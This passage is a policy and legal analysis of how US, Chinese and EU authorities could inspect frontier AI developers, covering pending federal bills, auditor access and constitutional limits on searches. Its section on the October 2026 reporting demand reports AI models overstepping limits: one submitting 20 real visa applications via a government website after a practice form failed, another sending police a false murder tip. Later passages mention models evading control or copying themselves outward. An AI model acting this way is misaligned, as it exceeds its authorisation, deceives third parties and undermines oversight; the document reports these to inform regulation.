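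Under section 6(b) of its founding statute, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to file special reports without suspecting them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it used this power to make Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI answer questions about their investments and partnerships. In 2023 it had opened a consumer-protection inquiry into OpenAI and sent the company a long demand for information about how it trained its models and assessed their risks. The FTC made frontier developers hand over records in these inquiries to look for unfair competition and harm to consumers. A question about loss of control over an internal model would fit those purposes less well.

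The broadest federal power is section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. It lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including by inspecting records, premises and property and taking sworn testimony. These powers cover nearly everything an investigator of an AI developer would need. The information must serve the Act's purpose of national defence, but *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) shows that Congress has repeatedly widened that term, which now includes protecting critical infrastructure.

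The government has used section 705 mostly for surveys, in which the Commerce Department sends questionnaires to companies in an industry and reports on the industry's condition. Bullock and colleagues note that, when they wrote, the department's last such assessment of the AI sector dated from 1994. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Act to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training runs, the security of their weights and the results of safety tests. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) described the start of the reporting in January 2024. That September, the department proposed making this reporting a regular duty (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, 2024). President Trump revoked Biden's order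 in January 2025, before the proposal had become a final rule.

Biden's use of the Act met objections that courts never resolved. Critics argued that a law about production can't be used to restrict an industry, and that AI presented no national emergency. Bullock and colleagues found both arguments legally dubious. Still, a court might take a different view of sending inspectors into a data centre, which is a much bigger step than sending a survey. The law's renewal has been another weak point, since its 2019 extension ran only to September 2025. Under Section 705, the power to collect information continues for two years after the Act lapses, though officials would find it harder to say what the information was for. The fine for refusal is at most $10,000, which is small for a frontier AI company, but the penalty also includes up to a year in prison, which an executive would take more seriously.

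Export controls cover fewer activities. Companies that export controlled goods, software or technical data must keep records, and Commerce officials can inspect those records, issue subpoenas and attach conditions to licences. Sharing technology with a foreign employee inside the United States can count as an export. The government has applied these rules to models, most visibly in June 2026, when it barred non-citizens from accessing two Anthropic models. But the inspection power is tied to the controlled item, so it helps officials learn who received a model much more than whether the model is safe.

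### What did Washington require in October 2026?

On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new AI task force, announced that developers must report incidents. Anthropic had just disclosed several of its own. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real one on a State Department website. It submitted 20 visa applications, none of which the department processed. Another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. It sent the tip in July, Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard about the incident in early October (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

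Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, printed the task force's whole statement. It calls on all AI companies to report incidents immediately, cooperate with law enforcement, repair any damage and put safeguards in place. The statement says, "This notification and remediation process is not optional," but it doesn't define an incident, set a deadline in hours or days, name a penalty or cite a statute. The only agreement it mentions is the nonbinding accord that the leading developers signed in September.

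*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, with 120 days to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. The task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process, which suggests that none existed when it declared reporting mandatory. The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA, the government's standards, signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agencies, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). One of its ten practices is to notify the government, but it describes all ten as voluntary.

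The guidance supplies the definition that the statement lacked. In a "control incident", an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. That definition would cover the visa applications and is much broader than the states' definitions. It also includes a category for near misses. If Congress or a state wanted a reporting duty to cover events like the Hugging Face attack, this wording would be a good starting point.

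By mid-November the administration was trying inducements. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) reported that the task force was encouraging regulators not to crack down on companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's site, says the advice was to limit liability for 12 months for companies that report voluntarily. Liability matters here because, as Hoefer points out, a candid report records what a company knew and when, which is evidence a prosecutor or plaintiff would want.

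The October requirement appears to be a political demand with no law behind it. Fischer and Presta, writing at the end of November, found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts. Developers may well comply anyway. The FTC chair, whose agency can issue compulsory orders, is one of the task force's leaders, and a company that ignored the statement would antagonize officials who have several other ways to put pressure on it. Such pressure can persuade a developer that wants good relations with the administration to report, but one that refused could reasonably argue that it had broken no law.

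### China's duty to cooperate

China's first general rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures, took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 19 lets the authorities inspect generative AI services and requires providers to cooperate. When asked, a provider must explain the source, size and types of its training data, how the data was labelled, and how its algorithms work. It must also give inspectors the technical and data support they need. The officials must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential.

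Article 17 also requires providers of services that could influence public opinion to undergo an initial security assessment and register their algorithms. In 2024, people at Chinese AI companies told the Financial Times that officials had come to their offices to test models, largely for politically unacceptable answers. The example shows that officials can test language models on site, and that a government can use such tests for purposes that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

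A provider that breaks China's Interim Measures faces penalties under the country's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Where those laws have no matching provision, the authorities can issue a warning or order a correction, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses. Like the EU's Act, though, the Interim Measures apply to AI that reaches the public. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to people in China.

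Older security laws fill some of that gap. Police rules from 2018 let officers enter the offices and machine rooms of internet companies, copy relevant information and ask managers for explanations. The Cybersecurity Law obliges network operators to assist the police and the security services in criminal and national security cases. More recent rules have added duties without changing this arrangement. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content, and amendments in force since January 2026 added AI risk monitoring and safety supervision to the Cybersecurity Law.

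### The powers side by side

The table shows what officials could demand under these laws if a developer refused to cooperate. It leaves out exemptions for military AI. It also leaves out constitutional and other limits on searches, which could narrow the powers listed in several of the American entries.

| Jurisdiction | Documents | Model | Staff | Premises | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
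| European Union | Yes, under Article 91 of the AI Act | Yes, under Article 92, for models within the Act's scope | No power in Articles 91 to 93 | Not for models as such; perhaps for products built on a company's own model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Required reports; more by subpoena | No | Testimony by subpoena | No | Up to $1 million per violation of SB 53; court order to enforce a subpoena |
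| New York (from 2027) | Required reports and ownership filings; more by subpoena | No | Testimony by subpoena | No | Up to $3 million for a repeat violation of RAISE; court order to enforce a subpoena |
| Illinois (from 2027) | As in New York, plus mandatory outside audits | No right for officials | Testimony by subpoena | No | Up to $3 million for a repeat violation of SB 315; court order to enforce a subpoena |
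| US federal government | Yes, through subpoenas, FTC orders and the Defense Production Act | Arguably, as "property" under the Defense Production Act | Sworn testimony | On paper, under the Defense Production Act | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison under that Act; prosecution for defying Congress |
| China | Yes, for public services | Technical and data support for inspectors | Explanations on request | Yes, under police rules for internet companies | Warning, order to correct, suspension of service; fines under other laws |

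## What would the bills before US lawmakers add?

Three federal bills from late 2026 would each give someone outside a developer the right to examine its models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to give licensed private auditors access. Congress has passed none of them. All three go further than the new state laws, which require developers to report but give officials no right to inspect.

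### Who would inspect, and when

FRONTIER has been through the most versions. It began in June as a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. LawAI, a legal research group, says the draft came out of months of negotiation between House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican who wanted federal law to override state AI laws, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. On 23 July the two members introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as fast for Congress. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that, after the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, wanted to add rules on containing models.

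Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revision, though he and Trahan are still talking. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act the next day.

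*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. The table adds the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025.

| | Who examines | When | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (December draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Before internal or external deployment | The Commerce Secretary can block a release |
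| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Before release | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Licensed private auditors | Continuously, with a report at least every six months | Fines, or an emergency order to stop work |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Before deployment | Recommendations to Congress |

The bills differ in how well they would cover a model that never leaves the company. SAFE would require a test before staff could use a model internally. MONITOR's approval requirement would apply to releases, so an undisclosed internal model might not trigger it.

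In September, Schiff had argued for closer supervision in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. He called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard and wanted a law requiring them at every company.

SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Enforcing a limit on speed would require deep access. After more than two months at Anthropic, METR still thought the company's true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If the legal limit were 2 times, that estimate couldn't establish whether the company had broken it.

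The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require developers to give the Energy Department a model's training data, weights and architecture details before deploying it. The department would test for dangers such as loss of control, then propose a permanent system of federal oversight. MIRI, a non-profit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, welcomes the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) but points out that it requires no disclosure before training or internal use. The bill would give officials the weights, a developer's most sensitive asset, but little information about how the company uses its unreleased models.

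### The July FRONTIER text

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, sets out an auditor's rights in detail. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on bigger companies. Trahan's revision may have changed any of these provisions.

| Developer | Size over the previous 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
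| Frontier developer | Any, once it has started training a frontier model | A public report on each new model it deploys; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A published safety framework, a yearly outside audit and quarterly summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuous assessment by a licensed auditor |

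The yearly audit of a large developer checks whether the company follows its own framework. The licensed auditor of a very large developer must also judge whether the framework is good enough, which matters because the company wrote it.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these auditors. An applicant must submit a plan that describes its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, and how it will prescribe and check corrections. It must also show that it is independent of the AI industry. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

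The bill defines that phrase as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor might therefore have to weigh new medicines against the chance of a mass-casualty attack. Two competent auditors could disagree about the same evidence, and a developer would have reason to hire the one more optimistic about the medicines.

The Under Secretary must revoke an auditor's licence if its plan was misleading, if it seriously departs from the plan or loses its independence, or if new technology makes its methods obsolete. An auditor also loses its licence if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This gives auditors a strong reason to report problems in writing. The threat of losing the licence has to be the main incentive for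 careful auditing, because the bill protects auditors from lawsuits over catastrophes except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

Very large developers would have to give their auditor timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for the assessment. The access section doesn't mention weights. An auditor could argue that "systems" includes them, while a developer might reply that running the model on the company's own machines is enough. Refusal could cost up to $1 million, and each further day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that refused for 90 days would risk up to $90 million. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance.

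To protect trade secrets, a developer may impose reasonable, narrowly tailored security rules on the licensed auditor. In its report, the auditor must describe any significant limit on its access. For the yearly audits of large developers, the bill specifically lets the company require auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to copy documents or take notes. The public gets a redacted version of each report. If an official thinks the company has removed too much, the Under Secretary must review the redactions within 30 days. The licensed auditors' reports and supporting materials are exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

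Government officials would learn about a very large developer mainly through its auditor. The auditor would have to send each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't negotiate over the wording before the government saw it. This would differ from METR's pilot, in which each company could withdraw before approving what METR published about it. Officials could also demand the supporting materials and order an extra assessment, for example after an incident. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model's release, development or internal use.

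These powers would help considerably in the case of the official who suspects that staff are using an undisclosed internal model. The July text covers risks from internal use, so the auditor could ask for usage logs and test results and question the engineers. But the auditor's mandate concerns frontier models, and the suspected model might not meet the bill's definition.

### Why a compute threshold can miss the best models

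Lawmakers chose 10^26 operations because training on that scale used to be a fair sign of a leading model. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and averages 40% of that speed. A developer with 100,000 such chips would need about 29 days to reach the threshold. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the computing would cost about $140 million.

In December, however, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He attributed most of the recent growth in models' abilities to better algorithms, and wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Officials therefore can't rely on outside estimates to tell which models the law covers.

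Suppose a company trains model A with 2 × 10^26 operations. Over the next year, its researchers find methods that achieve the same results with a third of the compute, so a model as capable as A now needs about 6.7 × 10^25 operations. The company then uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train model B, which is more capable than A. The July FRONTIER text would cover only A, so the auditor would have no right to examine the better model. However, the text counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, so repeated updates could eventually bring B within its scope.

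If efficiency tripled every year, the threshold would have to fall to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two to keep covering models with the same abilities. But the bill allows the Under Secretary only to raise it, and directs the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithms, which are a reason to lower it. The EU's presumption of systemic risk begins at 10^25, so it would cover both A and B.

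The bill's spending tests apply only to companies that have already trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold, so they don't solve the problem. A company could earn $6 billion and spend $12 billion on AI in three years without having to report to the government, as long as each of its models stayed below the 10^26 threshold.

A test based on spending alone would cover that company and all its models, including B, as well as a company that spent heavily and sold nothing. The July text requires both spending and revenue for its upper tiers, so a company like Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model, would probably avoid the audits however much it spent. But a spending test at $1 billion would miss a small team that trained a dangerous model for $140 million. It might also cover a carmaker that spends that much on self-driving software, unless lawmakers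 limited it to general-purpose models.

With a capability test, the law would apply to any model that can do certain dangerous things, such as break into a well-defended network. This criterion comes closest to what lawmakers care about, and the June executive order already lets the National Security Agency select models for testing this way. But somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law covers it, and if that is left to the developer, the developer decides whether inspectors may come. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by using spending to decide which companies must admit inspectors, and capability to decide which of their models need the strictest checks.

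### Objections and the sponsors' answers

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills but think its biggest problem is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The Commerce Secretary would be able to issue emergency orders almost at once, which partly answers the objection. Rep. Sara Jacobs also argues in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the bill can adapt as the technology changes. But the Secretary would have to know about a dangerous model to halt it, and the evaluators who might find it would arrive much later.

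The July FRONTIER text would be no faster. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Very large developers would then have to hire a licensed auditor within a year of the first licence going to an auditor with room for a client. Even if that licence were granted the day the rules came out, a developer could wait about 18 months before hiring anyone, and the first report might take another six months. The yearly audits of large developers could begin sooner, because those auditors don't need a licence.

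Finding qualified people is another difficulty, particularly for SAFE, which would need government evaluators at every covered company. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) addressed the shortage in its answers about the June draft, which would have raised CAISI's budget from $15 million to $100 million a year and let it pay experts more than the normal federal scale. If each expert cost $500,000 a year, that budget would pay for 200 of them, a large team for an AI regulator. Developers could still offer those experts more.

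More money won't immediately produce reliable methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a federal blueprint from OpenAI because its main requirements, including risk evaluations and outside audits, depend on methods that don't yet exist. The same criticism applies to FRONTIER. An Under Secretary who took the licensing standard literally might find that no applicant could meet it, but relaxing it would lead to licensed auditors whose approval meant less than the public assumed.

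Private auditors may not be independent of the developers that pay them. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups asked for mandatory, independent audits, with safety standards set by the government. Under the July text, the developer chooses and hires its auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, as regulators of other industries have found. The bill would require licensed auditors to disclose their funding and prove their independence, and would have Congress's own auditors report on the market every year. For the yearly audits, it also forbids payments that depend on the result. These rules would stop a developer from buying a particular finding, but the developer could still choose a different firm next time.

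Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have a different worry. In 2024 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed California's SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed, arguing that programmers would hesitate to build on models that someone might be able to shut down. FRONTIER's emergency orders could raise the same fear, since by default they cover modified versions of a suspended model. The orders bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone unconnected to the developer who runs a downloaded copy would probably not be bound, which protects independent programmers but means the government could not recall a dangerous model after its release.

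It is also unclear whether someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model would have to count the compute used to train the original. If so, a university lab could become a frontier developer after a few hours of fine-tuning. The bill's basic reporting duties have no minimum company size, although Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, said the bill focuses only on a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). His description is accurate for the bill's audits.

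The sponsors have changed their position most on state law. In July they presented FRONTIER as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The advocates' letter asked Congress to let states go further than federal law, and Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. If one of them passed in that form, California could still add its own inspectors.

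### What the developers propose

Anthropic has written its own bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the confidential draft, which Politico obtained in October. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to tell the department.

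The dispute was mostly about when the government could block a model. Under the draft, it could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

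Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called Anthropic's draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are now. FRONTIER's July text uses the same casualty and damage figures as the draft, but its list of dangers is longer and includes chemical and nuclear weapons and unsupervised conduct by a model that would be murder or extortion if a person did it. FRONTIER's emergency orders can also stop a model's development, whereas the reported account of Anthropic's draft mentions only release and use.

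An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as sensible policies that the company had been advocating to federal and state lawmakers since June. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 20 October that the company said it would revise the bill after the criticism. Even the original version would have brought outside evaluators into every covered company, so Anthropic and its critics disagreed less about whether outsiders should examine these companies than about what the government could do with their findings.

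## How far do search, trade-secret and speech rights limit inspections?

If Congress passed one of these bills, a developer could challenge it in court. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. The Fifth makes the government pay for property it takes and lets people refuse to incriminate themselves, and the First limits the government's power to make people speak. An inspection law could probably satisfy all three if it were well drafted, but probably not if it let officials enter whenever they liked and read whatever they found.

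### Why inspectors usually need a warrant

In 1963 a San Francisco man repeatedly refused to let housing inspectors into his home without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that he had a right to refuse. But it also made the warrant that inspectors need, called an administrative warrant, much easier to get than a police search warrant. Police looking for stolen goods need probable cause to believe that the goods are in a particular building. A housing inspector only has to show a judge that the visit follows reasonable standards for choosing buildings, such as the time since the last inspection.

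On the same day, in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Court applied the rule to a locked warehouse. It also said that an agency can subpoena a company's records if the demand is limited, relevant and specific, and if the company can ask a judge to review it before facing a penalty. The Court didn't question licensing schemes that require an inspection before a product goes on sale, which helps bills that would require tests before a model's release.

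The majority expected most people to let inspectors in without a warrant. Justice Tom Clark, dissenting, pointed to Portland, Oregon, where home inspections were voluntary and occupants had turned inspectors away in 2,540 of 16,171 cases, about one in six. He feared that warrant applications would overwhelm the courts. This is much less of a concern with frontier AI because there are few developers to inspect.

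The Court returned to business inspections in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). Bill Barlow, who ran an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho, had turned away a federal workplace-safety inspector. Nobody had complained about the firm; it had come up in the agency's selection process. The Court sided with Barlow because the statute covered almost every workplace in the country and gave inspectors "almost unbridled discretion" over whom to search and when. The government objected that owners would hide hazards while an inspector got a warrant. The Court replied that a judge can issue one *ex parte*, meaning without telling the owner, so the inspector can still arrive unannounced.

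### The exception for closely regulated industries

Inspectors can sometimes inspect without a warrant in "closely regulated" industries, where owners know that inspections are part of the business. The Supreme Court first recognised this exception for liquor and gun dealers, then extended it to stone quarries in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981). A federal inspector was checking whether a Wisconsin quarry company had corrected 25 safety violations when its president stopped the visit after about an hour. The Court held that the inspector needed no warrant, partly because the mining statute required at least two visits a year to surface mines and four to underground ones, and owners could look up the standards they had to meet. Inspectors also couldn't force their way in. If an owner refused entry, the government had to sue, and the owner could ask the judge to protect trade secrets.

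In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court upheld a police inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard that had turned up stolen cars. It set three conditions for inspecting a closely regulated business without a warrant:

1. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. The regulation must need warrantless inspections in order to work.
3. The statute must be an adequate substitute for a warrant. It must tell owners that inspections will happen and what they cover, and it must limit inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

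The exception did not apply in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and an owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Court struck down this rule because owners had no opportunity to object to a neutral decision-maker, such as an administrative law judge, before being punished. Providing that opportunity need not burden the police much. An officer can issue a subpoena on a simple form, and only an owner who objects needs a hearing. If the officer suspects that the owner will alter the register in the meantime, the officer can guard it.

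The hotel owners won by challenging the rule as written, not any particular search. An AI developer could try the same approach soon after an inspection law took effect.

### Would AI developers fall within the exception?

Under present law, frontier AI development probably doesn't fall within the exception that allows some warrantless inspections of closely regulated industries. In *Patel*, the Supreme Court counted only four such industries in 45 years: liquor, guns, mining and junkyards. It held that hotels didn't qualify, although they needed licences and had to meet sanitary standards. Frontier developers don't need a licence, and the new state laws mostly require them to submit reports.

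A federal licensing law would strengthen the government's case. In *Patel*, the Court found nothing inherently dangerous about running a hotel, whereas several AI developers have warned that their models could help people carry out mass-casualty attacks. The government's case would not fail just because the rules were new. In *Dewey*, the Court thought it absurd that a hazardous new industry such as nuclear power could never face warrantless inspections for that reason.

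Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting in *Dewey*, argued that the exception had rested on the idea that people who enter a regulated business accept its inspections, and that quarry owners couldn't have accepted rules that came later. He warned that Congress could now call any industry dangerous, regulate it heavily and do away with warrants. Today's AI developers could make the same complaint. Stewart lost, but the Court also warned in *Patel* against letting the exception swallow the rule, so a statute that worked only if a court put AI in the same category as mining would be risky.

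State constitutions may further limit state inspection laws. New York's highest court declined to follow *Burger* under the state's constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992), so a New York statute couldn't safely rely on the federal exception.

### Testing a law on surprise inspections

Suppose a statute let inspectors enter a frontier developer's offices at any reasonable time, without notice or a warrant, to read training logs and interview staff, and made refusal a crime. If frontier AI isn't a closely regulated industry, the statute would fail under *Patel*, because the company couldn't object before facing punishment.

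If frontier AI is closely regulated, the statute has to meet the three conditions in *Burger*. Preventing catastrophic accidents and attacks is plainly a substantial interest. It would be harder to show that inspectors can't do their work if they need warrants. The government would argue that an engineer can edit a log in seconds. But Los Angeles said much the same about hotel registers, and the Court answered that this argument could be made for any record-keeping rule. A less intrusive option would be for developers to send the regulator a daily digital fingerprint of each log, a short code that no longer matches the log if anyone changes it. Surprise matters more when inspectors want to see what staff are doing that day, since a developer with an hour's warning could shut down an unauthorised model.

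The statute would probably fail the third condition as written, because "any reasonable time" is close to the wording that the Court found too loose in *Barlow's*. Congress could fix this fairly easily. There are so few frontier developers that the law could require inspections of all of them every quarter, leaving officials no choice over whom to search. The law should also name the logs that inspectors may read. The Court in *Barlow's* called for particular care with documents, and a developer's training logs may be stored alongside its source code and research plans.

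| Version of the power | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena for named logs, with time to object | Survives | *See* and *Patel* approve of this procedure |
| Unannounced visit with an administrative warrant | Survives | *Barlow's* allows *ex parte* warrants based on a neutral plan or specific evidence |
| Immediate entry in a defined emergency | Survives if narrow | *Camara* leaves room for emergencies |
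| Quarterly visits without a warrant, under a detailed licensing law | Uncertain | Depends on whether AI is closely regulated and whether warrants would defeat the purpose |
| Entry at any time without a warrant, with punishment for refusal | Fails | Too much discretion, and no chance to object |

The safest law would therefore use subpoenas and administrative warrants for most inspections, require developers to preserve their logs as soon as they receive a demand, and allow immediate entry only in emergencies. *Camara* gave health quarantines and the seizure of unwholesome food as examples of urgent action. A model copying itself to outside computers would be a reasonable equivalent. A suspicion that staff had been using an unsafe model for six weeks usually wouldn't justify immediate entry, because the official could ask a judge for a warrant that afternoon.

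Officials also need to be honest about the purpose of an inspection. Under *Burger*, inspectors may use evidence of a crime that they find during an inspection, and police officers may carry it out. But under *Patel*, a search is administrative only if its main purpose is not ordinary crime control. If investigators already suspect an executive of fraud and want proof, they should get a criminal warrant.

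### Can staff refuse to answer?

An inspector's right to enter an office doesn't include a right to make employees answer questions. Employees are free to tell the government what they have seen at work, as the Supreme Court noted in *Barlow's*, but an official who wants to compel testimony needs a subpoena or a similar legal order. Even then, the Fifth Amendment lets an engineer refuse to answer a question if a truthful answer could help convict the engineer of a crime.

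Companies have had no privilege against self-incrimination since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906). In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a person who keeps a company's records must hand them over even if doing so incriminates that person, although prosecutors can't tell the jury who produced them. An investigator could therefore get a log showing that someone switched off a safeguard, even if the engineer who did it declined to explain why.

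The government can overcome a witness's refusal to testify by granting immunity. *Kastigar v. United States* (1972) allows it to compel testimony if prosecutors don't use that testimony, or any evidence derived from it, against the witness. This could be worthwhile when officials mainly want to find out what a model did, but it makes the witness much harder to prosecute. An AI law that creates more crimes will also let staff stay silent more often.

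### When does a trade secret become a taking?

A training log can reveal methods that cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars to work out. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay compensation if it takes them. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency safety data in order to sell pesticides. The agency wanted to publish some of the data and use them to assess rivals' products.

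The result depended on the confidentiality rules in force when Monsanto submitted its data. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that the company had marked as trade secrets. If the EPA broke that guarantee and Monsanto didn't get adequate compensation through arbitration, there was a taking. The Court found no taking for data submitted before that period, when there was no such guarantee, or after it, when the statute set out in advance how the agency could use the data. Even for the middle years, Monsanto couldn't stop the agency and could only sue for money later.

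On this reasoning, an inspector who reads a training log and keeps it confidential probably takes no property, because a trade secret is valuable when rivals don't have it, and they still wouldn't have it. The government would face a much greater legal risk if it published the method or passed it to a contractor building a competing model. Developers would surely want any inspection law to include a firm promise of confidentiality, which would also strengthen their claim to compensation if the government broke it.

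*Monsanto* fits internal models less well. The Court stressed that Monsanto had handed over its data in exchange for permission to sell pesticides, but a developer that keeps its model to itself may get nothing in return for opening its records. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) made this difference more important by refusing to treat permission to sell raisins as a special government benefit. In 1984, the *Monsanto* majority thought that a heavily regulated company couldn't count on secrecy without an express promise. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed, noting that regulation was no lighter after 1972, a period in which the majority accepted that Monsanto could expect confidentiality.

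The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose, without legal authority, trade secrets they learn at work. The penalty is up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. But another statute can authorise the disclosure, and *Monsanto* held that the Act doesn't guarantee confidentiality to companies. The Act also doesn't clearly cover an auditor who works for a private firm. If Congress relied on licensed auditors, it would need to impose a separate confidentiality duty on them, with penalties for breaching it.

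### Reports raise more speech problems than inspections

A California law requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post documentation about their training data on their websites, according to Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic's *Trade Secrets 2026*. Elon Musk's xAI has brought trade-secret and free-speech claims against the law. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

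In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* reports that the judge accepted that training data could be a trade secret, but found that xAI hadn't shown its own data or methods to be unusually sensitive. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that xAI could still win on this point with better evidence, although OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without apparent difficulty. The trade-secret claim would be even weaker against confidential inspections, which wouldn't reveal anything to competitors.

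Speech claims are stronger when the government requires new statements, such as a risk assessment, than when it inspects existing records, because reading a log doesn't make the company say anything. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government has fairly wide latitude to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in advertising, but much less to require opinions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online businesses write reports on how their services might harm children. The court found that the rule probably violated the First Amendment, even though the state would have kept the reports confidential.

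A developer could cite *NetChoice* if a law required it to give its opinion of how dangerous its model was. The comparison isn't exact, because the California reports concerned children's exposure to harmful content, and whether a model can break into a network is closer to a question of fact. Still, a self-reporting requirement may be more vulnerable to a speech challenge than an inspection, even though lawmakers tend to think of self-reporting as the gentler option.

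### Europe allows review afterwards

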